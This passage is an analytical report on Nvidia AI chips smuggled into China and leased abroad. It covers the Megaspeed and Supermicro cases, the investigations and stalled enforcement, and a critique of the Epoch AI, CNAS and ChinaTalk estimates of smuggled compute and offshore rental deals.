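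The gap could have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. The Trump administration scrapped the system, but a company that had rushed to buy before the deadline could easily have ended up with more GPUs than it had room to install. An Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored quantities matched the gap. Some GPUs may also have been in data centers that Nvidia did not visit.

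Storage becomes a less plausible explanation with time. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg published its findings, and few companies would leave over a billion dollars' worth of fast-aging chips in boxes while customers were waiting for them. Still, Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Megaspeed denies making any and says it complies with US export controls.

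Nvidia's assurances became more cautious over time. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, and that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

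Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. This discrepancy is separate from the one between imports and inspections, which is the same size. It could help explain Nvidia's early confidence, because inspectors working from an incomplete list of sales can find every chip on the list and still miss tens of thousands of others.

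The same investigation raised doubts about Nvidia's ban on sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025 and that Commerce has since allowed it to send only parts and replacement components. But Malaysian trade records list at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300s, a Blackwell model, worth about $787 million, among Megaspeed's November 2025 imports. Another supplier may have sold them, or they may have come from an earlier order. Bloomberg's total of 136,000 runs through that month, so it probably already includes these chips, and they should not be added to the gap.

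Only circumstantial evidence connects the missing GPUs to China, and none of it places a particular server there. In a 2024 investor presentation, Megaspeed described in Mandarin a very large cluster in "a specific area" that it didn't name. BitcoinEthereumNews reports that a Chinese company with the same branding advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks through public records, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

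### The investigations and the promised census

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement of November 16, 2026, by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about both Megaspeed and the Supermicro case, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

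Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of local law. Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations, but by November 2026 Malaysian authorities were investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent its imported AI hardware on to other countries, Tom's Hardware reported. The Malaysian inquiry is the most relevant for counting chips because export records could show whether the servers left the country. As of November 11, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

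In the same month, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published list of serial numbers, matched against Nvidia's sales, could close the gap or confirm it. A simple headcount would be much less convincing because it would record what Megaspeed holds in late 2026, a year after Bloomberg's count. Inspectors also need to check that the machines work, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

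The missing GPUs count as smuggled if they are in China, and as rented if they are running in a Malaysian data center for a Chinese customer such as Alibaba, which leases capacity from Megaspeed. Only GPUs in storage or in use by other customers count as neither. The 50,000 should therefore not appear in both the smuggling and rental estimates.

### DeepSeek's alleged Blackwells

Reporting on smuggled chips rarely names an AI lab, but DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is an exception. Its strong, apparently cheap models are the best-known case of results that seem too good for the declared chips. DeepSeek and High-Flyer say they used A100s and H800s acquired before Washington cut off sales of each, Fortune (2025) reported. In early 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US was investigating whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls with the help of third parties in Singapore,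 according to Fortune's (2025) coverage of the fraud case there.

In December 2025, a press report alleged that DeepSeek had used several thousand smuggled Blackwell GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions the accusation that the company set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the GPUs onward.

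"Several thousand" is vague, but if it means 3,000 to 8,000 chips with the performance of a B200, they would provide 7,500 to 20,000 H100e. That would be a small part of China's total but a serious training cluster for one lab, so the accusation matters more to explaining DeepSeek's performance than you would expect from the number of chips.

The alleged method is plausible. A temporary data center would serve the same purpose as the dummies in the Supermicro case, but with working machines. It would be hard to detect from outside because the import records would be genuine and the inspector would have seen real GPUs. Confirming the story would require export records from the host country or serial numbers from a cluster in China.

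The court cases do not identify a lab as the final user, and recent public statements in Washington do not settle the matter either. At the Senate Banking Committee's December 2026 hearing, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that advanced chips had gone to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers used others remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He did not name any developer in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

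Even if the accusation is true, the Blackwells could have contributed only to DeepSeek's later models, not to the ones that made it famous at the start of 2025. B200s did not enter the Supermicro scheme until that spring, after those models were released.

### Stalled cases at the Commerce Department

In autumn 2026, reporters turned to how Washington had handled the smuggling cases. On November 9, the New York Times reported that Commerce investigators had spent months on Megaspeed when their work suddenly stopped (excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, 2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the work stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

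EconoTimes reports instead that Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. The two departments' joint statement is consistent with that account, since it describes an orderly handover after the inspection in Singapore. They issued it partly to rebut what they called inaccurate reporting. Both accounts may be true. Nvidia's lawyer could have contacted officials at about the time prosecutors wanted the case, and the sequence alone does not establish that the contact caused the pause. Congressional Democrats are investigating whether it did, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

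CBS News made a broader allegation on December 3, reporting that dozens of Commerce investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others frustrated investigators so much that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, other former officials described chaos and micromanagement under Lutnick.

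Former officials may hold grudges, and the public cannot check their accounts against case files. But the claim that dozens of cases stalled is specific, and more than one former official alleges a failure to act. The two departments point out that the administration has charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor investigations. This does not refute the allegation, because some cases can succeed while others stall. Lutnick may have to answer the allegation under oath. Mollman and Feldman report that the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

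The allegation also affects how to read the court record. If dozens of investigations stalled in 2025, the small number of charges is weaker evidence of how much smuggling took place that year, and the detection rate may be lower than the known cases suggest. If the FBI has taken over those investigations, some of the missing cases may yet become public.

### Nvidia's links to Megaspeed

Nvidia's connection to Megaspeed was closer than an ordinary supplier's. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia says it banned sales. Stanciuc reports that in late summer 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, and asked whether Kessler's bureau had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. About a year later, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing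 business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Huang. According to the joint statement, Nvidia's ban began in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its records.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. His testimony describes his belief at the time and does not establish what happened to the GPUs.

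Huang resigned on November 12 and had returned as chief executive by the time he testified three weeks later. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, linked the resignation to the scandal over his reported affairs with Alice Huang and an Nvidia executive. Martin did not attribute it to a finding that Nvidia or Megaspeed had smuggled chips, so the episode should not affect an estimate of how many chips reached China.

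### Who bought the chips

The Financial Times pointed to third-party data center operators more than to leading AI labs. These operators buy servers, often already assembled into racks, and sell computing time. Their role makes sense given the prices and the difficulty of repairs. An operator can spread the cost of a smuggled cluster over many customers, and a large company can use the GPUs without importing them itself.

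Other buyers had little to do with frontier models. The broker William arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 GPUs for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was large enough that Nvidia staff inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed, according to Epoch AI.

In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. They bundled the chips into larger contracts and bought them through uncredentialed companies. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that traveled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong or the mainland between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, so the average one was worth about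 as much as one eight-GPU server.

The C4ADS evidence is unusually firm because it comes from official procurement and trade records. But it covers only chips named openly in a document, and C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low. A lab that buys thousands of GPUs through a private operator would not appear in university contracts, so the records cannot show that research institutes were the main customers.

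The reporting does not rule out that leading labs trained on smuggled chips. A lab could rent a cluster from one of the operators inside China, and neither the dealer nor the reporter who saw the sales contract would necessarily know. But the operator could also divide the same GPUs among a bank, a university and several small startups, or use them to run finished models. The chips in these reports can be counted toward China's total, but apart from the accusation against DeepSeek, the reports give no sound basis for assigning them to a particular lab's model.

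## Estimating the total of smuggled chips

Prosecutors and reporters have uncovered only part of the smuggling, so a national total has to include a guess about the rest. In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate, 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025. That is roughly as much compute as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the true value being between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

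Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways. The first starts from known cases of diversion, in which chips leave lawful trade, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The second estimates resale in China by multiplying the number of sellers by how much each one sells. Ideally the two results would agree, since every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold. The arithmetic can be done by hand, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

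### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI's list of diversion cases has twelve entries from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, while the other ten entries add up to about 30,000.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. The midpoints of those ranges are three quarters of Supermicro's chips (106,000 H100e) and half of Megaspeed's (55,500 H100e). Adding the other 30,000 H100e gives a total of about 191,000 H100e.

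Epoch AI then makes a general deduction for false or exaggerated allegations. Its central assumption is that reports are 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000 H100e. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light through prosecutors or journalists. If that share is 25%, the true total is four times the known amount:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

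Epoch AI's own median estimate for the diversion side is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That is close to 610,000 for this kind of estimate, and counting a little over a quarter of Megaspeed's missing chips, instead of half, would eliminate the difference.

The detection rate matters far more:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e | Part that nobody has reported, H100e |
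|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

By comparison, raising the assumed accuracy of the reports from 61% to 94%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range, raises the total only from about 470,000 to 720,000.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's numbers are more consistent with each other. Epoch AI models the number of sellers with a lognormal distribution, for which the median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. That gives 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. However, a rate of 28% would lower the hand calculation to about 540,000, close to Epoch AI's median, so the published results do not show which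 range the simulation used. The choice mostly affects the low end of the estimate.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI took most of its resale method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist assumed that 38 to 150 vendors in China were selling banned chips in 2024. They based this range on The Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 sellers, which roughly matched their own search of three Chinese websites, and allowed for the true number to be half or double that. They assumed the average vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

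The same square-root rule gives middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips per seller per year, or about 118,000 chips in total for 2024.

Some smuggled chips bypass dealers because the final user arranges the import. To include them, Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers and brokers, which raises the estimate from 118,000 to about 144,000 chips. A reporter browsing online shops would also miss some intermediaries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Chinese financing filings in which a drone distributor owns banned Nvidia servers bought from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. According to the filings, the AI company Moonshot rents those servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

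Multiplying the middle values probably gives a lower total than these assumptions imply. A few large sellers account for much of the volume in a market like this, which raises the average above what a typical seller handles. If yearly sales per seller follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2,700 chips, and 75 sellers whose volumes vary independently would sell about 200,000. Grunewald and Fist used a single average for the whole market in each run of their model. Epoch AI lets volumes differ between sellers but includes a shared component, since a shortage or a crackdown affects all of them.

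The weakest input is sales per seller. Grunewald and Fist collected news reports that suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, the bottom of the range they chose. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell 15,000 chips, about an eighth of the central figure. Grunewald and Fist set the range higher because reporters had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest operations may avoid the press. But they also note that reporters are more likely to cover large orders. The resale estimate therefore depends on how many sellers make deals that large, which nobody has measured.

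Online listings offer a rough check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all the listings would imply that nearly 100,000 chips were on offer in December 2024. Some of the listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same stock. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

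For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters had published counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the US government blocked H20 sales, with a near-maximum of 40,000 chips a year, about the rate of Gate of the Era's reported sales in those months. Its estimate of resold chips over the two years has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

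### What the simulation adds

Most of the inputs are uncertain by a factor of several, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of calculating the total by hand from one value for each input. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range left after cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of results. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 repetitions for its own estimate.

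The hand calculation would give about 77,000 H100e if every diversion input were at the low end of its range, and 2.7 million if every one were at the high end. The simulation's main use is to account for how unlikely it is that all the inputs are off in the same direction. Its interval is therefore narrower, from 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

But the simulation adds no evidence. If the assumed range for the detection rate is wrong, drawing from it 200,000 times won't correct it. A simulation can also make an estimate look too certain by treating related errors as independent. When Epoch AI split 2025 into three periods, a high draw in one period tended to cancel a low draw in another, so it added a random factor that moves all three together.

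Epoch AI combined the diversion and resale estimates by averaging their draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because some of its quantities come from indictments. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging lets occasional very high draws raise the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. Picking one side at random in each draw would be more cautious. The interval would then start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. Even Epoch AI's own interval leaves a 5% chance that the true total is below 290,000, so its claim that a total above 300,000 is "almost certain" is too strong.

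The number of smuggled chips that could have contributed to a particular model depends on when it was trained. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100e smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, which do not add up exactly to the combined median. It spreads the 2024 figure over the year in line with Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, which places about a third of it in the last three months. A lab that finished training in autumn 2024 could therefore have drawn on a national pool of perhaps 110,000 smuggled H100e, about a sixth of the headline total.

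### CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI compared

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. They modeled two routes, one through small sellers and one in which smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk and send part of the stock to China. For the second route, they assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the small-seller route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong.

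Later evidence seems to support the second route. Nine months after the paper appeared, prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, in which one Southeast Asian company allegedly bought about 80,000 GPUs. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs went to China, the company diverted 37% of its imports, just under the range the paper assumed.

CNAS (2023), an earlier report by the same authors, gave a best guess that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. It gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Their estimate for 2024, made two years after that report, is eleven times that number.

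ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025 starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds a simulation of 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three, in which the CNAS median is 136,000 chips:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
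| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | – | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about the mix of chips. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist assumed that about two thirds were H100s or H200s and that most of the rest were A100s, which are much weaker. Epoch AI assumed 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed a roughly even split between Hopper and Blackwell chips. It cited the B200 shipments in the Supermicro indictment and a Financial Times report that B200s were the most widely available model. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Blackwells made up about 30%.

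Epoch AI stresses this difference in chip mix, but its higher chip counts matter at least as much. For 2024, its count is 24% higher than CNAS's, and its average chip is 24% more powerful. For 2025, its count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, and its average chip is about 19% more powerful.

ChinaTalk also simplified by counting CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, which narrows the gap. Based on CNAS's own mix of chips, they would equal only about 103,000 H100e, and using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to around 415,000.

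News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, which is a reason to be wary of its narrow interval for that year. If the model had adequately allowed for undiscovered smuggling, its total would already have included large cases like this one, and the news should not have raised it by 30%.

Each estimate's median lies within the others' intervals, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the three estimates share evidence. Epoch AI used CNAS's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and its basic range for their sales. ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 result unchanged. For 2025, both added the same Financial Times report and the same Supermicro indictment. If The Wall Street Journal's 70 sellers were mostly middlemen offering one another's stock, all three estimates would be too high.

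Epoch AI added its smuggling estimates to its chip ownership data the day after publishing them, so the totals for China that analysts take from that data also depend on the model.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its central estimate of that share on research into other offenses, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. For example, investigators who seize Hao Global's bank records can reconstruct deliveries they could not have stopped.

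The comparison with tax evasion probably still overstates how much chip smuggling the export authorities detect. Tax agencies receive returns from most of the population and can audit a random sample to estimate what they normally miss, but no agency inspects a random sample of exported GPUs. In mid-2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, the Commerce Department's export control bureau had six officers abroad to cover East, South and Southeast Asia, and its enforcement budget was about $55 million. By their estimate, the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double that budget. If dozens of the department's investigations also stalled in 2025, as former officials allege, the detection rate for that year could be well below 25%.

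Other considerations suggest a higher detection rate. Almost all the chips come from one company, and the largest schemes are hard to hide because thousands of servers need a building and a power supply. Journalists also look for chip smuggling, while few look for ordinary tax evasion.

The detection rate also rises over time as more cases are discovered. Epoch AI's list could not include Greg Lui's alleged shipments of up to 8,500 GPUs, because authorities did not arrest him until October 2026. Adding such cases to the list requires raising the detection rate too, because the model already allowed for undiscovered cases in 2024. Keeping the rate at 25% would wrongly add about 27,000 H100e to the total.

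Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on prosecutors or sellers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers at $35,000 to $50,000 per GPU, it would represent 64,000 to 91,000 GPUs.

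Two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling. China may attribute a server to the country that assembled it, while Malaysia records the country it was shipped to next. The gap between their figures also covers only one route and only goods declared as servers. Still, it makes very low estimates of the total harder to defend. Searching trade records for chips by name finds far less. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) found only $13.4 million worth that way.

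### Two cases supply most of the total

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the compute on Epoch AI's list and still 84% after the discounts for chips that may not have arrived. With 80% accuracy and a 25% detection rate, the formula multiplies every H100e in a known case by 3.2, so a judgment about one company can change the national total by hundreds of thousands:

| Assumption about the two cases | Hand-calculated total, H100e |
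|---|---|
| Midpoints for both | 610,000 |
| No Megaspeed chips reached China | 430,000 |
| Only $510 million worth of Supermicro servers did | 370,000 |
| Both of these low assumptions | 190,000 |
| All the chips in both cases did | 900,000 |

The evidence since April 2026 points in opposite directions for the two cases. Grunewald notes that Jensen Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. If Huang is right, Megaspeed should add nothing to the total of smuggled chips. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in Megaspeed's warehouses, so zero is still a low estimate.

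The Supermicro case looks stronger. Bloomberg has identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. According to Grunewald, the servers it bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the prosecutors' allegation that most of the servers went elsewhere.

The detection rate may not apply to large cases. Dividing by 25% assumes that for every giant scheme in the news, about three more of the same total size remain undiscovered. If the two known giant schemes are the only ones and the rate applies just to the smaller cases, the hand calculation falls to about 225,000 H100e. This is probably too low, but it shows that most of Epoch AI's total comes from assumed large schemes that had not been discovered by April 2026.

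A previously unreported smuggling network may have since come to light. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is 1.5 times as many chips as on Epoch AI's entire list. They would amount to 240,000 H100e if they were all H100s, or about 410,000 if they matched Epoch AI's mix for 2025. The hand calculation implied 460,000 H100e of unreported smuggling, so this network could account for most of it.

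The report should be read with caution because it relies on two unnamed sources and it is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's. If it is accurate, though, a total below 300,000 is hard to believe.

### Smuggling in 2026

Grunewald forecast that smuggling would play a smaller part in 2026. He expected China to acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Licensed H200s would supply about 60% and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. The remaining 15% or so would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips illegally made abroad. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that share equals about 120,000 H100e, so smuggled chips would supply at most about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for 2025.

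Epoch AI also thought a decline was possible, because the US government had loosened its rules and broken up several large smuggling operations. But the forecast depended on the equivalent of about 480,000 H200s arriving legally. By November, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Buyers who could not get licensed chips still had a strong incentive to buy smuggled ones.

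The cases from 2026 are too few to test the forecast. In October, Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment held perhaps 350 GPUs. Prices are also inconclusive, because the tripling of H200 server prices in China over the year to October could mean that fewer smuggled chips were arriving or that demand had grown faster than supply.

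Newer estimates suggest that smuggling remained substantial. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that smuggled chips made up about 22% of China's AI compute, according to a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). Fist was a director at this think tank when he co-wrote the CNAS paper. The institute expected China's total compute to reach 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year. If the 22% applies to that total, China will have about 1 million smuggled H100e. Subtracting Epoch AI's 660,000 leaves some 350,000 for 2026, which is less than in 2025 but about three times the maximum in Grunewald's forecast. The subtraction mixes two models, so it gives only a rough idea of the pace of smuggling.

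*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure, with more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips having ended up in China. The Supermicro case allows a rough conversion from power to chips. If 80,000 GPUs need 100 megawatts, then 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million GPUs, or about 2.1 million H100e with the same mix of chips. If each chip needs 50% more power, the total is still 1.4 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's median and near the top of its interval. Some of the difference may be chips that arrived in 2026.

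Enforcement is also changing. The same Korean article reports that the US is increasing its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and plans to have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the money. It also cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. More officers should uncover a larger share of the smuggling, and may produce more cases even as the trade shrinks, so a detection rate of 25% will be unreliable for 2027.

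## Tracing what Chinese companies rent abroad

When a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia or Japan, only data and finished models cross the border, so the chips don't have to get past customs as smuggled GPUs do. Until November 2026 such rentals were generally treated as lawful, so the evidence for them comes from reports of business deals rather than indictments. These reports often give precise figures for how many chips a company has reserved, but less information about how many are running and whether the company uses them to train models or to serve customers.

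### How an offshore lease works

Chinese companies rent advanced AI chips abroad because US rules make it hard for them to buy the chips there. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply these chips to a company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, even if the chips are going to a third country. The requirement was still in force in 2026, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, for example, can't buy B200s for a site in Malaysia unless the seller gets a license.

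In a lease, a non-Chinese company buys and owns the GPUs, and the Chinese customer reserves them, often before the operator has installed them. Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year contracts in Southeast Asia, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. GPUs lose value quickly, and few operators would buy thousands of them for a customer who might leave after a month. A long reservation gives the operator a predictable income to borrow against. For the customer, the lease is closer to buying a cluster in installments than to ordinary cloud computing, where users pay by the hour and share machines.

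The customer then has to get its training data to the cluster. For text, an ordinary commercial network link is enough. If a lab trains on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at about four bytes each, the dataset is 60 terabytes, which a link of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 hours. Video takes up far more space. Sending five petabytes of it over the same link would take 46 days, so flying the data over on hard drives can be quicker.

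The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from China to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a model in a data center there. The newspaper didn't name their employer, so the report is good evidence that some companies use this method, but the trip can't be attributed to any particular lab.

Once the data has arrived, engineers can run the training from China. They start the run, watch the error rate and restart when something fails, while technicians on site replace broken parts. The owner of a rented cluster bought the hardware openly and can get service from Nvidia, so its chips should spend more of the year working than smuggled ones.

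The finished model is much smaller than the data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and the same 10-gigabit link can send it to China in under half an hour. The lab can then run it on H20s or Huawei chips, so China's visible chips can handle inference for models trained on GPUs rented abroad.

### Why distance does not prevent large training runs

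A cluster 4,500 kilometers away, roughly the distance from Beijing to southern Malaysia, can still be used for a large training run if all the GPUs are at that site. Splitting them between the two places would severely slow the run, because GPUs in training exchange results constantly. Light needs about 45 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fiber, and real cables add to the delay because they take detours.

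But the GPUs exchange those results with one another, and in a rented cluster they are all in the same building or on the same campus. The exchange doesn't go through Beijing, so the distance doesn't slow the cluster. An engineer there only waits a fraction of a second longer for the reply to a command.

The objection would apply to a cluster split between two countries. If the Chinese and Malaysian halves were training a model with 100 billion parameters, and had to exchange a two-byte correction for each parameter after every step, they would send 200 gigabytes each time. That would take 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about six months. Researchers have developed methods that let distant sites synchronize less often, but a lab that can rent a whole cluster in one place doesn't need them.

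This limits how a lab can combine rented chips with its other compute. A company with 10,000 GPUs in China and 10,000 in Malaysia can run two large jobs at once, or train abroad while it runs experiments at home, but it can't easily use all 20,000 as one cluster.

### The reported deals

The reported leases varied greatly in size and in how far they had progressed. The H100e figures below use an assumed 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

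| Customer | Operator and place | Chips | H100e | What the reports support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | A plan, with hardware worth about $2.5 billion |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor, Malaysia | No count | – | A lease of unknown size |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | A $1.2 billion contract |
| INF Tech | An Indonesian data center | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | Chips in use for training |
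| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | No count | – | Training of its leading Qwen models |

ByteDance's arrangement with the cloud company Aolani is the largest for which a chip count is available. At 90,000 H100e, it would provide nearly three times as much compute as all the smuggled chips that prosecutors have specifically traced to China. But The Wall Street Journal described it in 2026 as a plan, which could be reduced, delayed or cancelled.

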